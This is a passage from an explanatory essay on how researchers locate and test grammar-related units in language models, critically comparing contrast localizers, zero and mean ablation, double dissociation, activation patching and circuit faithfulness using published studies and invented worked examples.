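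A neuron could also qualify without responding to categories. If it raises the probability of a few common nouns, such as *time* and *people*, it will often be a top contributor before nouns. The researchers could check for this by choosing neurons with one set of nouns and testing them with another, but they don't describe doing so.

The comparison with random neurons has a similar weakness. The key neurons were selected because the model's prediction depends on them, so disabling them should disturb the output more than disabling random neurons would, whatever they encode. The 1,395 candidates that failed the chi-squared test would have been a better control. These neurons also contribute strongly to predictions, but their contributions don't clearly differ between categories. If disabling them rarely changed a noun to a verb, the case for specialised neurons would be much stronger.

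## Does switching off the responsive units damage the model's grammar?

Suppose an MLP neuron has an activation of 1 inside every object clause and 0 everywhere else. It passes every contrast, and a probe can read the clause type from it without error. If its output vector is all zeros, though, the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, and removing it would not change the model's predictions. Training is unlikely to produce an output vector of exactly zero, but it can produce one that is very small or that points in a direction later layers don't use. Measuring the neuron's activations can't show whether its output vector is like this.

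Ablation can show whether a model relies on a unit. The researcher sets the unit's activation to a fixed value, usually zero, and compares the model's behaviour with that of the intact model. Ablating a disconnected neuron changes nothing. If ablating a unit makes the model worse at grammar, the model was relying on that unit in some way.

The two main studies of this kind test grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model that falls from 80% to 50% on a phenomenon has lost all the knowledge of it that the benchmark can detect.

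### Ablating the "language network"

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the standard brain-imaging localizer to language models almost unchanged. They presented 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve nonsense words to 18 models, and ranked the units of the residual stream by Welch's t. They ran the language ablations in ten of these models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, ablating the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of units. The smallest of these shares is about 160 of the 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For comparison, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and averaged the results over three draws.

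Ablating language units that made up only 0.125% of a model's units reduced performance on BLiMP and two other language benchmarks, with an effect size of 0.8. Ablating random units had an effect size of 0.1. When the ablated language units made up 1% of the total, the models could no longer produce English. Every intact model continued *The quick brown fox* with *jumps over the lazy dog*. With random units ablated, four of the five models shown still did so, and one wrote about a lazy lamb. With their language units ablated, all five produced gibberish. Mistral, for example, mostly repeated the word *fool*.

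The contrast between sentences and nonsense strings can find units that matter far more to a model than most others do, but it doesn't separate grammar from word meaning. Switching those units off doesn't separate them either, because a model that can't finish a familiar phrase will fail almost any test. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs, whereas a language model receives every task as text and can't do any of them without its language units.

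The damage varied across tasks. In GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and judging the sentiment of a text than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences. The researchers suggest that the inference tasks may depend more on other units. Alternatively, the models may have been closer to guessing on those tasks from the start, so their scores had less room to fall.

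### Ablating units for 67 grammatical phenomena

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a narrower contrast, between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and located a separate set of units for each BLiMP phenomenon in seven models. As described earlier, they found mostly the same units in two halves of the data. To test whether the models use these units, they used 500 sentence pairs to select the top 1% of units, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other 500 pairs. They repeated this with smaller and larger sets of units. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points.

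| Share of units set to zero | Loss from responsive units | Loss from random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Switching off 0.5% or 1% of the units clearly does more damage when they are the responsive units than when they are chosen at random. At 5%, the choice of units makes little difference. Losing that many units seems to harm a model so much overall that any specific effect is hard to see, and accuracy can't fall far below 50% in either condition. The experiment therefore works only for a limited range of percentages.

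The loss also varied widely between models, around the average of 7.61 points. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while DeepSeek lost only 0.76 and the other four lost between 3.92 and 5.54. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would be 3.9 points. The same procedure selected the same share of units in every model, but DeepSeek's accuracy hardly depended on them. A researcher who looked only at response differences would have drawn the same conclusion about DeepSeek's units as about Gemma's.

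Across the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relation between how stable the responsive units were, measured by the overlap between the units selected from each half of the data, and how much accuracy the model lost when those units were ablated. Stability therefore can't replace ablation as a test of whether units matter. The comparison is limited, though, because the overlaps were all high and because a model that handles a phenomenon poorly has little accuracy to lose on it.

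Kryvosheieva's group selected units by their activation at the last token of each sentence. In a left-to-right model, that activation can affect only the prediction of what comes after the sentence, whereas BLiMP compares the probabilities of the words within it. The activations used to select the units therefore had no effect on the model's score. Accuracy fell because the ablation also silenced the units at earlier words, where the localizer hadn't measured their response. The result shows that the models use these units somewhere in the sentence, but not that they use the response the contrast detected. To test that, a researcher could measure the response at the word where the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong, then ablate the unit at that word alone.

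### What else activates the agreement units?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the sets of units for different phenomena. No unit in any model belonged to all 67 sets, although one unit in Gemma belonged to 52. The clearest family was agreement, which BLiMP divides into three categories: subject and verb (*the dogs bark*), determiner and noun (*these dogs*), and a pronoun such as *herself* and the noun it refers to. The table shows the average overlap between the top 1% of units for an agreement phenomenon and other sets.

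| Overlap of agreement units with units for | Percent shared |
|---|---|
| other phenomena in the same agreement category | 23.10 to 68.91 |
| the other kinds of agreement | 15.26 to 23.17 |
| a changed noun or verb | 13.33 |
| grammatical phenomena other than agreement | 5.72 to 8.23 |
| a random selection | 1 |

The third row comes from a control for word meaning. The researchers replaced the first noun in grammatical sentences with one of similar length and roughly similar frequency, then did the same with verbs. They checked by hand that the new sentences were still grammatical. The units that best separated the original sentences from the altered ones made up 13.33% of the agreement units. Because this overlap is smaller than the overlap among the three kinds of agreement, Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units primarily capture syntactic distinctions.

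That conclusion seems too strong, since 13.33% is only slightly below 15.26%. It's also well above 5.72% to 8.23%, so agreement units apparently have more in common with units that respond to a change of word than with other syntax units. This may be because some agreement units respond to anything unexpected. A random noun often makes a sentence odd, and so does a verb that disagrees with its subject.

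However, the figures aren't fully comparable, although they use the same measure and samples of about 1,000 pairs each. The sentences for each grammatical phenomenon are usually similar in form, while the word-change set pools 15 pairs from each of the 67 phenomena, including the agreement ones. Pooling favours units that respond in many kinds of sentence, and such units are more likely to turn up in any other set. A fairer comparison would pool 15 pairs from each phenomenon outside agreement and measure the overlap with that set.

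Comparisons across languages give better evidence that the responses are partly grammatical. In Gemma, the units for agreement in English overlapped 9.99% with those for Russian and 2.22% with those for Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement. Units that responded only to particular English words wouldn't produce this pattern. But these overlaps only show which units respond, and the researchers say further interventions are needed to show how much the shared units matter to agreement.

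None of this involves syntactic complexity. Both sentences about the reporter and the senator are grammatical, so a unit that detects errors should treat them alike. A unit that helps the model track an open relative clause may do so equally well whether or not the following verb has the right ending. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammar involves more than detecting violations, and they plan to study rare structures, ambiguity and long-distance dependencies. Their results make it more plausible that contrasting complex and simple sentences would find units that matter, but they haven't tested that contrast.

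### Hard and easy arithmetic

The closest analogue to a contrast between complex and simple sentences comes from arithmetic. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) compared 100 hard problems with 100 easy ones in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. All the problems asked for a sum or a difference, but the hard ones used numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones used numbers from 1 to 20. In both contrasts, the two sides require the same kind of processing, and the harder side presumably requires more of it.

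This contrast comes from research on the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that respond more strongly to harder tasks of many kinds. If the contrast finds units that deal with difficulty, ablating them should do more harm on harder questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues had already tried the contrast on ten models, and they saw this pattern in three and less clearly, if at all, in the others.

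Jamaa and colleagues extended the test to 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ranked units by Welch's t and, in separate runs, set the top 1%, the bottom 1% and a random 1% to zero, using 15 different draws for the random group. They then tested the models on three multiple-choice mathematics benchmarks. Ablating the top units didn't lower performance significantly more than ablating the two control groups on any of them. On MATH, a set of 4,914 questions, ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage than ablating the top or random units.

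The bottom units in the ranking are those with the lowest t, and t has a sign. A unit with a t of −10 is reliably more active on the easy problems, and its activation distinguishes hard from easy as well as that of a unit with a t of +10. The unresponsive units are in the middle of the ranking. The paper makes this result sound paradoxical by describing the bottom units as the least activated. The result shows that researchers can miss important units if they look only for higher activation on the difficult side, as the 2023 rule requires, but it doesn't show that units without a response matter more than units with one.

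The comparison between top and random units is more worrying for the method, though the study's limits may explain the result. The localizer covered only addition and subtraction, while MATH includes geometry, algebra and probability. Eleven models may be too few to reveal a small difference. Jamaa and colleagues recommend testing a wider range of problems and measuring inside each layer as well as at its output. A wider range of sentences would probably help a complexity contrast too.

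### A control group of unresponsive units

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a control group that really was unresponsive. They studied theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want or intend. A typical contrast is between a story about a person with a false belief and a story about an outdated photograph. Earlier studies had used ten stories of each kind. Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 for each condition, 1,400 in total, and built eight localizers from them.

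In 20 models, the researchers ablated (set to zero) the units with a significant response, up to 1% of the model. As a control, they ablated the same number of units with no significant response, choosing those with t-values closest to zero. Averaged over models and localizers, ablating the responsive units reduced performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical model (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). This was only 0.06 more than the reduction from the control ablation (interval 0.02 to 0.11).

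These two numbers imply that ablating the unresponsive units reduced performance by about 0.19, three quarters as much as ablating the responsive ones. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for this kind of statistical model, a language model with 60% accuracy would lose about 6 percentage points without the responsive units and about 4.5 without the unresponsive ones. The difference between the two ablations was clear for only two of the eight localizers and marginal for a third.

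The study supports the method but also shows how it can mislead. Using more stimuli and more models than earlier studies, it found that response differences did identify units that mattered more than others. But comparing the damaged models only with intact ones would have made the localizer's effect look four times as large.

### What setting a unit to zero does

A unit's activation may rarely or never be zero in ordinary use. Setting it to zero can therefore give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise this objection to the language-network study. They argue that when performance drops after a unit is set to zero, researchers can't tell whether the model needed the unit's information or the zero itself caused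 the drop.

Hanna and colleagues consider the problem especially serious because of outlier units, whose activations can be 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. Merely storing these units' values with less precision can ruin a model's performance. They argue that a localizer based on differences in activation is likely to select outliers, so the "language network" may consist largely of units that would badly damage the model when switched off, whatever contrast had been used to find them.

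A unit with unusually large values could pass a contrast and make an ablation misleading. Suppose most units in a layer have values around 1, but one is always near 20. It averages 20.0 on grammatical sentences and 20.5 on ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 1. With 500 sentences of each kind, t is 7.9. Setting the unit to zero changes its value by about 20, which is 40 times the 0.5 difference that carries the information about grammar. Later layers were trained with a value near 20 and may fail without it, even if they never use that difference.

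The shuffled-label control addresses part of the objection. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues assigned the sentence labels at random, the overlap in top units between the two halves of the data fell to chance. If outliers ranked high just because they are large, the two halves would still have shared many top units, so size alone doesn't get a unit selected. But the control doesn't rule out outliers like the one in the example, which are large and also respond to the contrast. It also doesn't test what happens when these outliers are set to zero.

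Comparing with random units doesn't show whether outliers caused the damage either, because outliers are rare and random samples usually miss them. Suppose a model has ten. A random 1% of units will contain none of them about 90% of the time, and three random draws will all miss them about 74% of the time. The random ablations will then look harmless, while ablating the localizer's units will do serious damage if they include even a few outliers. A better control would match each selected unit with one whose activations have a similar average size and spread but don't respond to the contrast. Researchers could also remove the outliers from the selected set and repeat the ablation.

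Mean ablation deals with the problem more directly by replacing a unit's activation with that unit's average over many inputs. In the example, the outlier would be fixed at about 20.25, so later layers would still receive roughly their usual input from it, but the outlier would no longer vary with grammaticality. This suits the 2023 inference better than zeroing does, because a response difference describes how a unit varies. Hanna and colleagues agree that mean ablation does less harm, but warn that it can still put the model in unfamiliar states. If several units normally vary together, fixing them all at their averages can create a combination that never occurs with real text.

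Kryvosheieva and colleagues report a version of mean ablation. Ablating the responsive units lowered accuracy by 7.88 points, and ablating random units lowered it by 5.82. The gap was 2.06 points, compared with 5.93 when they used zeros. This smaller gap doesn't clearly show that much of the effect came from zeroing, because they appear to have used a single average over all units in all layers instead of a separate average for each unit. In five of the seven models, this average was nearly zero, and the losses were almost perfectly correlated with those from zeroing. An outlier activation of 20 would still have dropped to about zero. In those models, the experiment largely repeats the original one and doesn't answer Hanna's objection.

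This result also doesn't show that the original effect was an artefact. In GPT-2, the overall average was often clearly different from zero. Setting hundreds of random units to an arbitrary nonzero number may do more damage than setting them to zero, which would explain why random ablation became so much more harmful. Ordinary mean ablation, which sets each unit to its own average, would distinguish between these explanations.

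### When other units compensate

An ablation can also underestimate a unit's importance. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both have an activation of 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. A later neuron adds them, subtracts 0.5 and sets negative results to zero. The model produces a plural verb whenever this later neuron is active. Switching off A alone doesn't change the verb, because B still activates the later neuron when the subject is plural.

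| Ablated | Later neuron with a plural subject | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5 | plural |
| A | 0.5 | plural |
| B | 0.5 | plural |
| A and B | 0 | singular |

Ablating only neuron A or only neuron B doesn't change the verb. Someone who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model needs at least one of them to form the plural.

Compensation can also come from a unit that is normally inactive. Let P be 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and suppose neuron A copies P. Neuron C, in a later layer, computes P − A, which is always zero in the intact model, so no contrast run on that model would find C. If a researcher sets A to zero, C becomes equal to P and can replace A.

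Ablating the top 1% of units together reduces the first problem, because neurons such as A and B respond alike and will probably both be in the selected set. It doesn't help with the second, because C won't be in that set. DeepSeek's loss of 0.76 points therefore has at least two possible explanations. Its responsive units may do little, or they may do a lot but other units can do the same work. Ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, so a small effect is weaker evidence than a large one.

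If a model gets worse after we ablate a group of 870 units, we know that some of them mattered, but not which ones. The group could also include units that didn't matter, like the disconnected neuron from the start of this section. A claim about one unit requires an experiment that isolates its contribution, for example by comparing the model's performance when the whole group is ablated with its performance when every unit in the group except that one is ablated.

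### Double dissociation

Even well-chosen ablations can impair a model across many tasks. A unit that keeps activations within their usual range may be essential to grammar, but it is equally essential to everything else, so it would be odd to say that it handles syntax. Researchers have to test the ablated model on other tasks to detect such damage.

One additional task isn't always enough. Suppose ablating a set of "grammar units" lowers accuracy on grammar by 25 points and on arithmetic by 4. This single dissociation could mean that the units are specific to grammar, or just that the grammar test is more sensitive to any kind of damage. Neuropsychologists faced the same ambiguity with brain-damaged patients, so they looked for a second patient with the opposite pattern. The invented results below show such a double dissociation in a language model.

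| Model | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 80% |
| Without the grammar units | 65% | 76% |
| Without the arithmetic units | 87% | 50% |

The two tasks must depend on the two sets of units to different degrees, because grammar suffers much less than arithmetic in the last row. If grammar were just more fragile, it would suffer more there too. Like any ablation result, this doesn't show what the units compute. For example, the grammar units might detect surprising words, and the grammar test might depend on surprise while the arithmetic test does not.

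Jamaa and colleagues tested for part of this pattern and found the opposite. On all three of their theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units selected by the arithmetic contrast reduced performance more than ablating those selected by the theory-of-mind contrast. One explanation is that the arithmetic contrast, which varies difficulty, selects units that matter for hard problems in general. If so, a contrast that uses complex sentences might select the same kind of unit.

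Tsvilodub and colleagues used two language benchmarks for comparison, one testing grammar and the other testing whether one sentence follows from another. Ablating the theory-of-mind units caused no clear loss on either benchmark, but the estimate was imprecise. They also couldn't establish that the loss was larger on pragmatic tasks, such as understanding irony, than on these benchmarks. In some models, the ablation affected tracking objects as they move between boxes about as much as it affected theory of mind. The units may therefore do something that all these tasks share.

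Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran the largest search for a double dissociation, using Chinese and English. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, they ablated language-selective MLP neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons by an attribution score that, like the one Saki Norouzi and colleagues used, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's predictions. Then they compared how much each ablation increased average surprisal on 44 new sentences in each language.

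Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Only those five models therefore showed a full double dissociation. A weaker test adds the two differences together, and this sum was significantly positive in every model. But the sum can be positive even when one of the differences is negative. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the estimates were +8.8 for the Chinese neurons and −4.2 for the English ones, so ablating the supposed English neurons may have harmed Chinese more than English.

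Wu and colleagues also ranked the neurons in nine models by response difference, meaning how much their activation differed between the languages. With this ranking, the Chinese neurons and the English neurons each had a significant specific effect in seven of the nine models, so at least five models showed both effects. Ranking by response difference therefore worked fairly well on this test, but the two rankings gave different results about which language had its own neurons. Wu and colleagues explain that a neuron can be very active for a language without the model depending on that neuron. They set neurons to zero, and they suggest that mean ablation and larger sets of sentences could strengthen the result.

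Chinese and English share hardly any words, so they should be much easier to separate than two kinds of English sentence. A double dissociation for syntax would require at least two sets of units and two matched tests. Kryvosheieva and colleagues have 67 of each, but they report each ablation's effect only on the phenomenon used to select the units. Testing every set on every phenomenon would require 4,489 combinations per model. It would show, for example, whether ablating the agreement units harms agreement more than relative clauses, and whether ablating the relative-clause units does the opposite.

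## What does replacing a unit's activation show that switching it off does not?

Setting a unit to zero can make a model worse at grammar even if the unit carries no grammatical information. Activation patching instead replaces the unit's activation with the one it has on another sentence. The researcher picks a sentence that should change the model's behaviour in one specific way. The experiment can then show what information the unit passes on and whether later layers depend on it.

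### Copying an activation from one sentence to another

Hanna and colleagues use the example of *The keys on the cabinet*, which should continue with *are*, and *The key on the cabinet*, which should continue with *is*. To patch a unit, a researcher runs the model on the singular sentence and saves the unit's activation at each word. The researcher then runs the plural sentence with the saved activations in place of the unit's own and lets the later layers compute as usual. If *is* becomes more likely relative to *are*, the unit carries information about the difference between *key* and *keys* that affects the verb.

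The size of this change is the unit's indirect effect. Let y be the probability of *is* divided by the probability of *are*. Then

indirect effect = (y on the plural sentence with the unit patched) / (y on the plural sentence) − 1

and researchers average it over many sentences. Here is one case with invented numbers:

| Input | Probability of *are* | Probability of *is* | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural sentence | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
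| Plural sentence, one unit patched | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Singular sentence | 0.03 | 0.30 | 10 |

The indirect effect is 0.25/0.1 − 1, or 1.5. The total effect, which comes from changing the whole sentence, is 10/0.1 − 1, or 99. The indirect effect is only about 1.5% of the total, but this percentage understates the unit's importance. The unit multiplied the ratio by 2.5, and five independent units that each did so would multiply it by about 98, nearly the whole 100-fold change from 0.1 to 10.

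The next table compares patching with ablation for three imaginary neurons, all on the plural sentence.

| Neuron | Value with *keys* | Value with *key* | Set to zero | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a constant value that later layers need | 5 | 5 | all predictions get worse | no change |
| signals a plural subject | 1 | 0 | *is* gains on *are* | *is* gains on *are* |
| signals a singular subject | 0 | 1 | no change | *is* gains on *are* |

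Ablation makes the constant neuron look important for agreement and misses the neuron that signals a singular subject. Patching gives the right answer for all three neurons. Patching also predicts a specific change, a higher y, rather than just worse performance.

Like ablation, patching can still miss a unit when other units compensate for it.

### Agreement neurons in older models

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used this measure on the transformers GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They tested six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. In some, the verb came right after its subject (*The athlete confuses*), and in others, adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separated them (*The farmer that the parents love confuses*). In GPT-2, the total effect for adjacent subjects and verbs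 was between 1,000 and 5,000. A total effect of 1,000 corresponds to preferring the right verb by about 32 to 1 in both sentences. With random weights, the total effects were close to zero.

The researchers then patched individual neurons, defined as dimensions of a layer's output, and looked at the 5% with the largest indirect effects in each layer. When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects grew towards the last layers of GPT-2. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the start of the network and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only one. Sentence structure therefore affects how GPT-2 produces agreement, but this depends mainly on whether anything separates the subject from the verb, rather than on how complex the clauses are.

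Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the method to English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They studied XGLM, which predicts the next word, multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words, and BERT-type models for each language. They again found one pattern across layers when the subject and verb were adjacent and another when they were separated.

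They also tested whether the neurons with the largest effects were specific to agreement by comparing the top 30 neurons for each English structure with the top 30 for other kinds of prediction. One baseline used common word pairs, such as *police officer* and *coaxial cable*. Patching a neuron from *police* into *coaxial* should make *officer* more likely relative to *cable*. Other baselines used plausible descriptions, such as *red apple*. The agreement structures shared many of their top neurons with one another and almost none with the baselines. In an untrained multilingual BERT, the overlaps between structures were near zero, so the sharing came from training.

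This is stronger evidence for syntax neurons than a response difference, because the ranking measures each neuron's effect on the model's choice of verb. However, the agreement structures all require the model to choose between verb forms such as *observe* and *observes*, while the baselines require a choice between nouns or adjectives. A neuron near the output that only raised the probability of verbs without *-s* would rank high on every agreement structure and on none of the baselines. It would take part in agreement but needn't represent anything about the sentence's structure. Mueller and colleagues say that their results are not conclusive evidence of neurons specialized for syntax.

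Most of the top neurons were also specific to one language. In XGLM, languages shared significantly more top neurons than expected by chance, but far fewer than different structures within one language did. In multilingual BERT, languages rarely shared any.

### Does one mechanism serve several constructions?

A better control would keep the predicted words the same while removing the structure of interest. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) includes such a control. In a filler-gap construction, a phrase appears away from its usual place. In *I know who the man liked*, *who* is the understood object of *liked*, so the sentence can end there. *I know that the man liked* still needs an object, such as *him*. The researchers studied seven of these constructions, including questions and relative clauses,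 in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

They patched a direction, or weighted combination of units, in a layer's output. Let b be the vector of activations on the sentence being changed, s the vector on the other sentence, and a the direction, a vector of length 1. The patched vector is

b + (s · a − b · a) a

This moves b along the direction until it is as far along as s, and changes nothing else. If a has a 1 for one unit and a 0 for all others, the formula describes ordinary patching of that unit. Boguraev and colleagues instead used distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the weights in a that best change the model's prediction.

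They trained directions on some filler-gap constructions and tested them on others. The controls were subject-verb agreement and sentences such as *Yesterday that boy liked* and *Yesterday that boy ran*, which require the same choice between *him* and a full stop but contain no filler. In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on new filler-gap constructions than on either control, at every word position tested. So the models use something common to these constructions beyond a preference for certain next words.

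The sharing was incomplete. Directions trained on other constructions transferred less well to relative clauses and embedded questions than to the rest, and directions trained on relative clauses didn't transfer broadly either. Directions trained on one-clause sentences transferred poorly to two-clause versions, where their effect dropped at the first verb and recovered only towards the last. A mechanism that handles one relative clause may therefore not handle other complex constructions or deeper nesting, which limits what it can show about syntactic complexity in general.

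### Necessary and sufficient parts

A set of units is necessary for a task if the model fails when only those units change, and sufficient if the model still succeeds when everything else changes. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a plural verb, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the model needs both neurons to produce the verb, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

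Ablating or patching a few units can show that they are necessary, but not that the researcher has found everything the task requires. To test for sufficiency, researchers keep the chosen parts' activations from the plural sentence and replace all the others with activations from the singular sentence. If the model still assigns *are* the higher probability, the chosen parts are enough to produce that result. A circuit is a small set of parts that passes this test.

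The usual score is faithfulness:

F = (mC − m0) / (m − m0)

Here m is the intact model's performance, m0 is its performance when every part has activations from the other sentence, and mC is its performance when only the circuit keeps its original activations. For agreement, performance is the total probability of verbs that agree minus the total probability of verbs that don't. With invented values of 0.60 for m, −0.50 for m0 and 0.45 for mC, F is 0.95/1.10, or 0.86. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that lower performance.

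Hanna and colleagues used circuits to test whether models have a part for language that is separate from their other abilities. They compared five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, with five functional tasks, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, matching *he* or *she* to a noun, and pluralizing invented words like *trult*. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they estimated the indirect effect of every connection between components (attention heads and MLPs). For each task, they kept the fewest top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained an average of 0.71% of a model's connections.

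The overlap of two circuits was measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Each circuit was also run on the other tasks to compute F.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median F on each other's task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits for formal tasks overlap with one another hardly more than they overlap with the circuits for functional tasks. But a difference in size limits how much two circuits can overlap by this measure. The circuit for a task about coloured objects had 3.00% of the connections, so its overlap with the agreement circuit couldn't exceed about 0.24 even if it contained the whole agreement circuit. Connections between MLPs appeared in every task's circuit and accounted for much of the overlap.

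Formal and functional tasks separate more clearly when circuits are tested on each other's tasks. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all five formal tasks in one cluster, with no functional tasks. The result was the same for circuits made of whole components and for those made of neurons, which here means single dimensions of a component's output. Overlap and F can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while F depends mainly on the most important ones.

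These results make it unlikely that a general syntax component accounts for most of the performance on every grammatical task. A circuit that recovers 85% of performance on its own formal task typically recovers 11% on another. If the tasks shared such a component, it would appear in every formal circuit, and a circuit for one task would recover much of the performance on another. The formal tasks also include recognising that roses are flowers, which concerns word meaning, so their cluster is not evidence of a mechanism for syntax alone. Researchers should therefore name the grammatical phenomenon that a unit affects instead of calling it a syntax unit. But none of the ten tasks varied complexity, and a threshold other than 85% could change the comparison.

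### When patching creates a new route

Patching sets part of the model to values from one sentence while the rest keeps values from another. The combination may be one that no sentence produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a three-neuron network to show how this can mislead researchers. For an input x, the neurons have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. The table shows the result of patching values from input 5 into a run on input 1.

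| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, intact | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, first neuron patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, second neuron patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, third neuron patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, sum of first and second patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher patches a direction that weights the first two neurons equally. Their sum is 1 on one input and 5 on the other, so patching raises each of them by 2. The output becomes 5, which wrongly suggests that this direction carries the input to the output. The first neuron never affects the output, and the second is always 0 in an intact run. The output changes because the patch activates the second neuron based on how the first differs between the two inputs.

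Makelov and colleagues report an apparent success in GPT-2 that they call an interpretability illusion. Given *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to*, the model should answer *Mary*, and information about the order of the names helps it do so. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry this information. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, measured in log-odds, but patching the whole layer, which contains the direction, increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so they don't reject the method.

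Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a direction both sides consider correct can fail the check. In the small network, removing the part of the third neuron's direction that can't affect the output makes patching produce 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the GPT-2 result a failure to find anything, because patching the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half still matters, since three such parts together would change the answer.

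The reply shows that this check can raise false alarms, but it doesn't explain why a direction would have a large effect when the layer containing it has none. That mismatch is still a good reason to doubt that GPT-2 normally uses the direction. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. The reply treats such effects as facts about how the network is built, whereas Makelov and colleagues want to know how the network processes ordinary text.

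The same problem can occur when patching a single neuron, even though patching each neuron in the small network gives the right answer. Suppose two neurons both have the value 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. A later neuron subtracts the second from the first, turns negative results into zero, and promotes *is*. With ordinary text the difference is always 0, so the later neuron is never active. If a researcher patches the second neuron from 1 to 0 in a plural sentence, the difference becomes 1 and *is* becomes more likely. The patched neuron appears to signal number to the verb, although no ordinary sentence uses this route. Patching both neurons together would leave the difference at 0 and reveal the mistake.

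A result from Mueller and colleagues may have a similar cause. In multilingual BERT, patching the most effective group of neurons for simple agreement had an effect of about 340, while patching all the neurons had almost none. They conclude that many neurons are sensitive to agreement and that others counteract them. They may be right, but the group's effect also comes from a mixture of activations that neither sentence produces on its own.

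*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested a wide range of intervention methods and found that they often put models in states outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the departure, but misleading if the departure produces the expected behaviour by a route the model doesn't otherwise use. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so a method for telling these cases apart can't be checked against known answers.

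### The paired sentence decides what a patch can find

A unit that has the same activation on both sentences always has an indirect effect of zero. In *The keys on the cabinet*, a unit may mark *cabinet* as part of a prepositional phrase, which would help the model ignore that noun when choosing the verb. The unit would do the same in *The key on the cabinet*, so patching between these sentences can't detect it. A better pair would be *The key on the cabinet*, which needs *is*, and *The key and the cabinet*, which needs *are*.

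Boguraev and colleagues found that, even within one construction, their directions worked less well when the training sentences were about people and the test sentences were about things, or the reverse. Linguists don't usually consider this difference part of the construction's syntax. An effect measured on one set of pairs may therefore be smaller on pairs that have the same structure but use different words.

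### A test for the reporter sentences

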